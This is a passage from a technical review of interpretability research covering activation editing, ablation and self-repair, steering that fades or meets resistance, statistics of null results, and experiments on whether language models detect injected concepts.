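They changed the internal representation of the current bit without changing the text the model had written. If the model uses the edited bit, its next answer should depend on the next move. Suppose the original bit is 0 and the edit changes it to 1:

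| Next move | Next bit without the edit | If the model uses the edited bit | If the edit just favours the answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the bit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flips the bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two explanations predict the same answer when a move keeps the bit and opposite answers when it flips the bit. This test is much stronger than checking whether the edit changes the output, because an edit that always pushes towards one answer can't give the correct result for every move.

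Shih and colleagues tested two sets of rules, based on the mathematical groups Q8 and D8. The model's next bit matched the result of applying the move to the edited state on 80% of trials in Q8 and 91% in D8. After control edits in random directions, it matched on about 2% of trials, because the model continued from the original bit. When they kept the edited state fixed and changed the move, the answer usually changed as the rules required.

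Another control ruled out that the edit simply carried an answer with it. It inserted an activation from a real run in which the model was in the desired state but the next move led to a different answer. The model's answer followed the current move on 80% of trials in Q8 and 90% in D8, and matched the inserted run's answer on the rest. The main results also held in Mistral 7B, with agreement of 93% and 94%.

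In these tests, the researchers supplied the correct text up to the edit. When Qwen wrote that text itself, agreement fell to 66% in Q8 but remained at 90% in D8. The edit also affected later steps, and the final answer matched the edited state in 72% of these runs in Q8 and 85% in D8.

A function vector for the same Q8 task produced the desired next state on 64% of trials, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But at most about 13% of its squared length lay in the part of the activation that held the hidden bit. The two interventions were therefore clearly different at the point of intervention, despite their similar effects on the output. Later layers might still have converted the function vector into a change in the bit.

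Blocking attention connections also revealed part of the route from the bit to the next answer. In Q8, blocking a single connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect. In D8, blocking any single connection removed at most 24%, but blocking four together removed about 69%. This is evidence for claim 4 in Q8 and for a more distributed route in D8.

The models had been trained to write down each state, and the edit did not work in models trained only on final answers. The experiment therefore illustrates good evidence for a usable state, but it does not show that steering vectors for honesty or refusal ordinarily change such a state. Honesty and refusal also have no exact rule for what should happen next.

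Researchers can still ask questions whose answers should change if the model uses the edited information. Suppose a vector makes a model place the Colosseum in Paris. If the model uses this as the location, it should now answer "yes" when asked whether the Colosseum is north of the Alps. There is no reason to expect this from a vector that only favours French words, but a vector that makes the model say "yes" more often would produce the same answer. Researchers can distinguish a changed location from a bias towards "yes" by also asking whether the Colosseum is south of the Alps, since the answer should change from "yes" to "no" if the model uses the new location.

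## What a missing or weak effect shows

Finding that an intervention hardly changes the output is usually weaker evidence than finding an effect, and it doesn't establish that the vector or component plays no role. Under Woodward's definition, one repeatable change in Y when X is changed is enough to show that X is a direct cause of Y. To refute that claim, researchers would need to show that no value of X changes Y under any setting of the rest of the network, and a typical experiment tries only a few values and settings.

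### When either component is enough

Suppose components A and B can each produce the right answer without the other:

| A | B | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | Yes |
| Removed | Working | Yes |
| Working | Removed | Yes |
| Removed | Removed | No |

An experimenter who removes components A and B one at a time will see no effect either time and may conclude that neither matters. Woodward's definition avoids this mistake because it allows her to keep B removed while she changes A.

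Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research systematically misses such causes. He uses a philosophers' example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. In overdetermination, both rocks hit the bottle together, and either alone would have broken it. In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Mueller thinks ordinary ablation would find the first cause in preemption and miss only the backup. But if the backup is perfect, removing the first cause doesn't change the outcome either, so ablation misses both.

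His remedy is to activate components as well as remove them. In the bottom row of the table, restoring A brings back the right answer. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) generalises this point. Disrupting a working run can find all the components when every one is necessary, but not when any one is enough. The reverse is true of restoring activations in a disrupted run. This is one reason the two directions of patching can disagree.

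Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components more often add to each other's effects, so removing one should make a small difference that a sensitive measurement can detect.

### When two routes oppose each other

Now suppose that a steering vector affects refusals by two routes. One adds 2 to the log-odds of refusing and the other subtracts 2:

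| Route 1 | Route 2 | Change in log-odds from steering |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | 0 |
| Blocked | Open | −2 |
| Open | Blocked | +2 |
| Blocked | Blocked | 0 |

The vector has no overall effect because its effects through the two routes cancel. Blocking either route alone produces a measurable effect, but blocking both does not. Detecting cancellation therefore requires blocking routes separately, unlike detecting redundancy, which requires removing components together.

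One component may also oppose another by reacting to it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the first component also removes this response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, less than a third of the first component's direct contribution.

### How language models compensate for ablations

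McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) ablated one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced each attention or MLP output with outputs from other prompts and measured the logit of the model's original answer. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to that answer. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

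Researchers had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. The Chinchilla model compensates even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary.

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. They found such self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the network made up more than the head had contributed, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

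Some of the repair came from the rescaling step before the logits. Removing a head tends to shrink the activation, and rescaling then amplifies what remains, even if no other component takes over the head's function. This amplification offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough guide.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the backups are removed too, using GPT-2 Small's task of completing a sentence with the right name. Ablating the three main name-copying heads reduced the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

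Gong and colleagues also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if researchers examine each component only in the intact network. Their method therefore removes the main heads first, then looks for components whose removal matters more than it did in the intact network. It ranked the known backups above most other heads, with an AUC of 0.941 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were missing. But in tests on other mechanisms, the method's ranking agreed only weakly with how much repair each head did.

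### Backups that were already active

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backups don't switch on after an ablation. They asked four models whether statements were true and found that one or two neurons in each carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved these neurons between their values for a true statement and a matching false one. On their scale, λ is 1 at the neuron's ordinary value, −1 at its value for the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. A later component's contribution to the right verdict was approximately

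contribution = own + γλ

where "own" is the contribution at the halfway point and γ is the slope. Suppose own is −1 and γ is −2. The component ordinarily contributes −3, and when λ falls to 0 it contributes −1. It seems to have come to the rescue, but it is only opposing the right answer less strongly. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

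The scale also shows that deleting a neuron's value need not remove the information it carries. If a neuron is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart, the halfway point is 2. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2, which is further towards "false" than the false statement. The same ablation gives a different λ for other pairs of statements, which may explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda observed.

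Ahmad and colleagues think this explains self-repair in general. That conclusion is too strong, because they relied on one main task and selected components whose output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsity. But they found the same pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 Small's name task, and the backup heads in Gong and colleagues' experiment were already contributing before the ablation. At least some backups therefore seem to be ordinary working parts whose contribution depends on other parts.

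### Steering that fades or meets resistance

Compensation may weaken the effects of steering as well as those of ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, layers tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. When they amplified one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. They suggest that steering may need to be strong enough to overcome this correction, though they amplified the model's own outputs and did not test steering vectors.

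In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) propose that later layers pull disturbed activations back towards regions occupied by natural activations. Steering would then work by pushing an activation across a boundary into another region. When they steered from English to Chinese and set the strength for each input so that the activation crossed the boundary, the output contained 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens than with a fixed strength. If they are right, weak steering may have no lasting effect even when the vector points the right way.

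Models can also recover after steering has visibly changed the text. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain ordinary subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a better explanation, although the steering continued. Llama restarted and improved in 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers, while the other models did so in fewer than 1%. None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart.

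The model didn't need to detect the steering vector to restart its answer, because reading the off-topic text was enough. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison.

It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. With steering still on, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance without any earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matched length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The correction may have been more helpful text than the passage, or some internal process may have counteracted the steering vector. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers, while ablating random features did not reduce successful recoveries. The 26 features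 therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts happened without them.

A judge who read only the corrected endings would underestimate the vector's effect. McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts, so their figures leave out any recoveries that happened without one.

The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports a small test in which larger Gemma 3 models became incoherent before steering could make them call a caracara (a kind of falcon) an owl. The author suspects that larger models recall facts through more redundant circuits. Commenters suggest that the steering vector was poor or that steering more layers would have worked. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because each would produce the same failure.

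### Effects that the experiment can't detect

An experiment can miss an effect because it records only the printed answer. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied how models answer questions about images that conflict with what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together changed many answers, but for 85.5% of those, ablating any single head left the answer unchanged. Single ablations still reduced the original answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. The heads looked redundant in the printed answers, but their effects were partly additive, as Mueller expected. Output probabilities may also miss an effect, since a signal can appear in intermediate layers and never reach the output.

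The edit may also fail to change its target. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a natural coding mistake in which the experimenter zeroes part of an attention layer's output after the layer has mixed its heads together, so the edit doesn't isolate any single head. A correct edit can also be incomplete if the same information remains at another token or layer. And if a model already performs at chance, an ablation can't make it much worse.

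Too few trials can hide an effect too. Suppose steering succeeds in none of 50 independent trials. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The largest rate compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The true rate could therefore be almost 6%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 trials. If the true rate were 3.8%, as for the restarts in Llama 3.3 70B, an experiment with 50 trials would produce none about one time in seven.

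The upper limit is much higher if the trials are not independent. If each of five concepts works on either all ten of its trials or none, the fifty trials provide only five independent observations, and the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%.

### Null results that do count against a mechanism

To test the hypothetical claim that two heads in layer 18 carry a model's refusals, researchers should state before the experiment how much they expect refusals to fall when they ablate the heads. They should check that the edit changed the heads' outputs and that their measurement can register a drop in refusals. They also need enough trials. If the model still refuses all of 100 independent harmful requests, the ablation prevents at most about 3% of refusals on requests of that kind.

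This would show that the model can refuse without the two heads, but the heads might still carry refusals if other components can do the same job. The researchers should ablate the known alternatives, first alone and then together with the two heads. If adding the heads to the ablation makes no difference, the result is strong evidence against the claim that they carry refusals on these inputs. Otherwise, as with a failed control, the researchers can often conclude only that the claim is not established.

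*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) meets several of these requirements in a model of gene activity. It tested whether the model's predictions depended on the attention heads that best matched known gene regulation. Masking heads, making their attention uniform and removing MLP outputs all left performance essentially unchanged. All six interventions altered the internal activations, and the selected heads affected the logits 23 times as much as random heads did, so the edits did change the model's computation. The unchanged performance is therefore good evidence that the model's performance does not depend on that small group of heads, though it doesn't exclude redundancy across many others.

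Researchers should not use redundancy to explain away every failed prediction. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) investigated whether a chest X-ray classifier relied on annotations in the images. Ablating one suspected head changed 5% of predictions, with no significant difference between images with and without annotations. Ablating three heads changed 10%, which the paper interprets as confirmation that the annotation signal is redundant. But predictions changed at least as often for images without annotations, and removing more heads would probably change more predictions anyway. If the heads redundantly carried the annotation signal, ablating them together should have mainly affected predictions for annotated images.

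## Asking models whether a concept has been injected

Evidence about whether a model can report an injected concept has to come from experiments that inject one, and its value depends on the controls.

### Lindsey's experiment

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models. He picked 50 words at random, including "dust", "bread" and "secrecy". For each word, he recorded the activation just before the model answered a request such as "Tell me about dust", and subtracted the mean activation for 100 other words.

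He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, he added the vector from just before this question until the end of the answer.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the answers. To succeed, the tested model had to answer coherently, claim to have noticed an injected thought, and identify the concept or something close to it. It also could not name the concept before claiming to have noticed the injected thought. Otherwise, it could have written "ocean" because of the steering, noticed that the word was out of place, and inferred that someone had injected it. Under the judging instructions in the original 2025 version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an answer also failed if the model denied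 having thoughts at all.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Lindsey ran 50 trials at each setting, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%. Without an injection, none of the nine models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials, so the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

He drew a concept at random for each trial, so 50 trials can't show whether every concept works occasionally or a few work nearly always. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues provide better evidence for Gemma-3-27B. They tested each of 150 concepts five times. The model succeeded on 32% of trials, but all of those successes came from 70 concepts. If every concept had a 32% chance on each trial, the model would have succeeded at least once on about 128 of them. It succeeded on roughly 69% of the trials with those 70 concepts,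 so differences between concepts explain much of its inconsistency.

Claude failed in different ways depending on the strength of the injection. When the injection was weak, the model usually just denied detecting anything. Sometimes it denied detecting anything but the concept still appeared in its answer, as when it added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When the injection was strong, the model talked about the concept, such as vegetables, instead of responding to the question. It also failed to notice some concepts at strengths where it noticed others.

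In Opus 4.1, success peaked sharply at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey built each vector at the layer where he injected it, so the peak may reflect better vectors, a more responsive injection site, or both.

In a related experiment, the effect peaked at a different layer. Lindsey asked the model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but supplied the answer himself, for example "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. When he added the vector for "bread" to the activations for the earlier sentence, the model more often claimed that it had meant the word. Injecting the vector after the supplied answer had no similar effect, and Lindsey used vectors for other words as a control. This is good evidence for claim 2, because the effect required injecting the matching concept before the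 answer.

The best layer for this effect was slightly past the middle of the network, and the layer two thirds of the way through was ineffective. Lindsey infers that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms. That is plausible, but the layer where an intervention works best is only a rough guide to where a mechanism is located.

### Random and reversed vectors

Lindsey injected random vectors to test whether any sufficiently large disturbance would make Claude report a thought, in which case the experiment would support only claim 1. Claude reported no thoughts until the random vectors were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it did so on only 9 of 100 trials. Concept vectors worked best at strengths 2 and 4, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the reports. However, random vectors are one of the weaker controls.

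Lindsey also reversed the concept vectors. At strength 4, reversed vectors made the model report a thought about as often as ordinary ones. But the opposite of "bread minus the average word" has no obvious meaning, and the words the model named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", formed no pattern.

This complicates claim 2. The model's choice of word clearly depends on the content of an ordinary concept vector, since it names the right word far more often than chance would predict. Whether it answers "yes" when asked about an injection depends on the vector's direction, but apparently not on the concept the vector is named after. Detecting an injection and identifying the injected concept therefore need separate tests.

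### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" more often. But he counted answers, and an injection can greatly raise the log-odds of "yes" without changing the answer if the model was nearly certain to say "no".

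In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured the logits in Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a concept into one sentence of the prompt and asked whether the model detected a thought there. They repeated the injections with factual questions like Lindsey's. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shift towards "yes" was almost identical for both kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of 0.01 logits. In this model, the answers to the detection question support only claim 1.

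The small model hardly seemed to detect the injections. Hahami and colleagues report 97% accuracy for the strongest injections at the first layer, but only after subtracting the model's initial preference for "no". That preference was 3.96 logits, and the injection shifted it toward "yes" by 3.19, so the model would still usually have answered "no". Claude, by contrast, said yes and named the concept. A general push toward "yes" may therefore explain the small model's logits without explaining Claude's reports.

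Hahami and colleagues also devised two tests in which a push towards "yes" can't help:

- **Location.** They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.
- **Strength.** They injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. The model was right up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

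Both abilities required injection in the early layers and fell to chance later, unlike Claude's peak two thirds of the way through.

These results show that the place and size of the disturbance affect the answer, a more specific version of claim 1. They don't establish claim 2, because a random vector might be just as easy to locate. The model may also be able to answer correctly without recognising an injection. When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of five sentences at layer 2, every attention head in the next layer increased its attention to that sentence more than to any other. That extra attention may simply make the model more likely to answer with the sentence's number. Asking the model to pick any sentence it likes would test this. If the explanation is right, the model should choose the injected sentence just as often.

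A follow-up paper, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), reports above-chance performance in five larger models but not in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Training on examples of the location task raised the small model's average accuracy from 9.6% to 60.6%, while training with random noise raised it only to 14.9%. A model can evidently learn to report where a concept vector entered, but its success after training is weak evidence of what models do without that training.

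### An urge to mention the concept

Adding the vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely whatever the question is, so naming the concept correctly is weak evidence that the model recognised an injection. Hahami and colleagues use Morris and Plunkett's term "causal bypassing" for cases where an intervention produces an accurate report without going through the internal state that the report describes. Detection seems less vulnerable to causal bypassing, since nothing about bread makes "yes" the natural answer to a question about injected thoughts.

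The philosopher Derek Shiller pointed to a less direct way the vector could lead the model to say yes. The vector may make the model more likely to bring up bread soon, and saying yes would give it a chance to. Similarly, someone who badly wants to talk about his new boat may say yes when asked if he has been anywhere nice. His answer depends on his preoccupation with the boat, but he hasn't examined his own mind to find it.

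Lindsey tested whether the model said yes only to create an opening for the injected concept. The revised question told the model to talk about a concept of its own choice if it detected no thought, so it could say no and still mention bread. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 9 of 50 trials (18%), which counts against that explanation. But with so few successes, the test could have missed a moderate fall in the success rate. "Yes" may also still be a more natural way than "no" to introduce a word the model is about to say.

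Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues checked how often steering alone produces the word. With the same injection, they asked Gemma-3-27B for the first word that came to mind. It gave the injected concept on 3% of trials, compared with 31% when they asked about injected thoughts. A simple tendency to say the word is therefore not enough to explain the higher rate. But the question about thoughts may bring out a tendency that the other question suppresses, so the gap doesn't prove that the model recognised the injection.

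### Raised uncertainty

An injection may make the model less sure of all its answers, which would move a confident "no" towards an even split and look like a push towards "yes". Control questions with the answer "no" can't distinguish these two explanations, so the test needs questions with the answer "yes", where uncertainty should make "yes" less likely.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) included both kinds in *Latent Introspection*, a study of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They added the vector while the model processed an earlier exchange and removed it before asking the question. The vector could therefore influence the answer only through the stored activations of earlier tokens, which attention can still read.

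Without further information, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% when they had injected nothing and 0.3% when they had injected a concept. When they added a document explaining how a transformer could have access to its earlier activations, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

Injection changed the probabilities of answers to simple factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, whether the correct answer was yes or no. This may not rule out uncertainty or a general push toward "yes", because probabilities near 0 or 100% change little even when the odds change a lot. A rise from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 82. If the probability of "yes" on a factual question began below about 1 in 40,000, the same multiplication would raise it by less than 0.2 points.

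On less clear-cut questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injection raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points. With some prompts, these questions shifted more than the question about injections did, so the effect may come partly from the model becoming less certain. Random vectors of the same length are a better control because they leave the question unchanged, and they had almost no effect on the answer.

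### Identifying the concept after the vector is gone

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They shuffled the list between trials and read the model's choice of number from its late layers as well as its output. The mutual information between the injected and chosen concepts was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it, out of a possible 3.17. The best of 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits.

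This supports claim 2 more strongly than naming does in Lindsey's experiment, because the vector was no longer active and a tendency to say "love" doesn't favour any particular number in a shuffled list. But the results were uneven. With the best prompt, the model chose "programming" almost every time that was the correct answer, but never identified "cats" or "bread". Nine concepts are also too few to show how widely the effect holds.

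The model might also succeed without recognising the injection. If the stored activations for the earlier text still carry "love", attention can find it much as it finds a word the model has read. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also found that the model identified concepts best with prompts for which it detected injections only at chance, so the information can be available without leading the model to report an injection.

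The effect is not very stable across models. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is below chance, so an injection made "yes" less likely. In the original Qwen model, falsely telling it that someone had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as telling it about the injection. The model can evidently respond to an intervention without being able to identify what kind it was.

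### Detection without content

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) argues that models detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is. Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers, but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Neither model claimed to detect a thought when nothing had been injected, though the controls had only 30 and 50 trials.

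Both models' most common wrong identification was "apple", which made up 75% of Qwen's wrong identifications and 21% of Llama's. If the models had partial access to the injected content, their mistakes should have resembled it, such as "cello" for "violin". But these figures cover only the trials where identification failed, so they don't show that the content was unavailable on the trials where it succeeded.

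Two interventions separate detection from identification more directly. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's initial "Ok" with the name of the concept, such as "Bread". At layer 35, this raised Qwen's rate of correct identification from 6% to 24%, while detection rose by at most 11 percentage points at any layer. In the second, they stopped adding the vector when Qwen began its answer. Detection barely changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the later half of the network.

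The timing also fits this explanation. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answers, and correct ones after about 43 words for injections at layer 35. Continued steering seems to have gradually made the right word more likely until it overtook "apple". On this account, naming depends on content through ordinary steering, and claim 2 is still not established for detection.

A detector that ignores content could still respond better to some concepts than others, because the vectors for those concepts may be longer or point in directions to which the network is more sensitive. The large differences between concepts in Gemma are therefore compatible with such a detector, and so is Lindsey's finding that Claude did best with abstract nouns such as "justice".

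Lederman and Mahowald also found a bias towards answering "yes" that Lindsey's factual questions could easily miss. They kept the story about a researcher injecting thoughts, but asked whether the researcher had injected them into a different model. At many layers, an injection made the models say yes to this question as often as to the original one.

At a layer where the original question had a clear advantage, strong injections still made Qwen claim on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. On 16% of coherent trials, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The detection rate at the same setting was higher, so some of the effect seems to depend on the question about the model's own activations. The relevant baseline for estimating that part is how often an injected model agrees with other strange claims. Subtracting only the false-positive rate measured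 on trials without an injection would greatly overstate it.

### Further controlled tests

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) reported a null result for eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered activations or the outputs of attention heads, asked the models whether anything had changed, and compared their answers with those from sham runs in which he altered nothing. Across 11,216 pairs of trials, the AUC for telling altered runs from sham runs was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

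Ferrara checked that the test could have found an effect. A specially trained model correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. In two models without this training, a simple classifier recognised the alterations from the activations with 96% and 75% accuracy, so the activations contained information that the models' answers did not reflect.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial, but it expressed less confidence after an alteration, with an AUC of 0.647. Claim 1 therefore holds for its stated confidence but is not established for its answer. The null result counts against treating detection as a general ability of language models. It doesn't contradict Lindsey's result, since the models here were much smaller and many of the alterations did not involve a recognisable concept.

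Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after testing six models that process images and text. Only Gemma-3-27B named injected concepts more often than steering alone could explain. It falsely reported an injection on 3 of 972 trials without one and never reported a random vector. Qwen3-VL-8B often detected concept injections without identifying the concept. It reported 61% of concept injections and 9% of random ones, but named the right concept on only about 3% of trials.

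Gemma's ability was also easy to disrupt. Replacing the plain grey image used in the original tests with a picture of an unrelated object cut detection from 45% to 15%, and full success from 35% to 3%. With a reworded prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought on 93% of trials with an ordinary picture and no injection. It usually named something associated with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple. A false-positive rate near zero therefore applies only to the prompt and kind of input tested, and researchers need to measure it again whenever they change either.

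### Detecting an injection is not yet introspecting

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend causally on that state. The dependence must be internal, so inferring the state from the model's own output doesn't count. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, not just turn the state into words.

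The last condition matters most for distinguishing introspection from detection. A car's dashboard warning light is usually accurate and depends on the engine through internal wiring, but the car doesn't introspect. Lindsey argues that a yes-or-no question provides indirect evidence that a model meets this condition, because a thought about bread has to become a judgement about having an unexpected thought before it can produce "yes". He acknowledges that he didn't demonstrate such a representation directly. The indirect evidence is weaker if an urge to mention bread or a general disturbance can also produce "yes".

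In an experiment by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues discuss, models that seemed to detect injections could not reliably distinguish them from matched changes to the text they were reading. The models may have detected an anomaly without identifying whether it came from their activations or their input. Detecting an anomaly may be part of introspection, but introspection requires more.

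Claim 3 has the least support. A model that reports an injected thought about bread might not report a thought about bread that arose from ordinary text, and most of these experiments don't test whether it would. Lindsey's experiment with supplied words comes closest, because Claude calls such words accidents even without an injection, so it must be using some information about what it would have said. Adding the vector for "bread" may imitate that information, or it may make the word seem appropriate in some other way. To find out which, one could let the model choose "bread" by itself and then cancel the corresponding direction in its earlier activations. If the model then called its own word an accident, claim 3 would have good support for this behaviour.

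None of these tests establishes claim 4, because they vary the injection and the question without identifying the components that link them to the model's answer. Lindsey speculated that the network contains a detector for activations that don't fit their context, and Macar and colleagues have since traced part of such a circuit in Gemma-3-27B.

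## Tracing the components behind an intermittent effect

Claim 4 is that identified components carry the influence from the injected vector to the model's answer. To support it, researchers have to find components whose removal weakens the effect and whose activation produces it. They also have to work out how these components connect and in what order they act. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, researchers study circuits as well as single features because many behaviours come from components that work together across layers.

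### Craver's test for the parts of a mechanism

Biologists also have to work out which parts of a system produce a behaviour. A roundworm backs up when someone taps its head, but many of its cells are not involved. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for identifying the parts that are, called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. For example, silencing a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML stops the worm from backing up, and tapping the worm's head to make it back up causes ALML to fire.

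Each half of the test rules out some candidates that pass the other half. Blood flow in the brain changes during mental tasks, but preventing the change doesn't stop people from doing them. Craver therefore rules out blood flow as part of the mechanism, in a passage that Baumgartner and Casini (2025) quote in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. The dormant direction described earlier is ruled out because ordinary inputs never change it, even though changing it changes a network's output.

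Craver wanted both kinds of change to be interventions in Woodward's sense, which affect the outcome only through their target. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* that this is impossible for the behaviour as a whole. They use the example of a mimosa, whose leaves fold when touched because some of its cells release potassium and lose pressure. The folding consists of what the cells do, so nobody can change the folding without changing the cells at the same time. A touch therefore doesn't affect the cells through the folding, so it fails Woodward's condition. Taken literally, Craver's test would imply that no mechanism has any parts.

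Loosening Woodward's condition creates another problem, because the touch might affect the cells and the folding separately. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest looking for other causes of the folding. If every cause anyone finds also changes the cells, the best explanation is that the cells are part of the folding.

Craver, Glennan and Povich reply in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* that experimenters don't really intervene on the whole. They set up its starting conditions and measure its final output. The tap causes the neuron to fire, and the firing causes the worm to move, so the neuron is part of the mechanism because it lies causally between the tap and the movement. Three experiments together can establish this, and each has a counterpart for injected thoughts:

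| Experiment | Worm | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Start the process and block the part | Tap the head with ALML silenced, and the worm doesn't back up | Inject a concept but reset the component to its value without an injection, and the model reports fewer thoughts |
| Activate the part by itself | Stimulate ALML, and the worm backs up | Inject nothing but patch in the component's activation from an injected run, and the model reports a thought |
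| Start the process and record the part | Tap the head, and ALML fires as the worm backs up | Inject a concept, and the component's activation changes when the model reports it |

Craver and his co-authors add that the part must do the same kind of thing, within overlapping ranges, in all three. Stimulating ALML hard enough can kill it, but brushing the worm's head with a hair never does, so we learn nothing about the ordinary response to touch from killing the neuron. Steering with a vector many times longer than any natural change has the same weakness.

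Baumgartner and Casini object that this reply abandons Craver's original aim. He wanted the relation between a mechanism and its parts to be something other than causation, a view that Craver and Bechtel (2007) defended in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*. The revised test detects only ordinary causes. The objection matters little for neural networks, where researchers want to find the causal path from the vector to the answer.

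Their other objection matters more in practice. A component that fails the revised test may still be part of the mechanism, so the test can't rule components out. Craver and his colleagues accept this, because a backup can hide the loss of a part in a living body, as in a network.

### Five hundred concepts in one model

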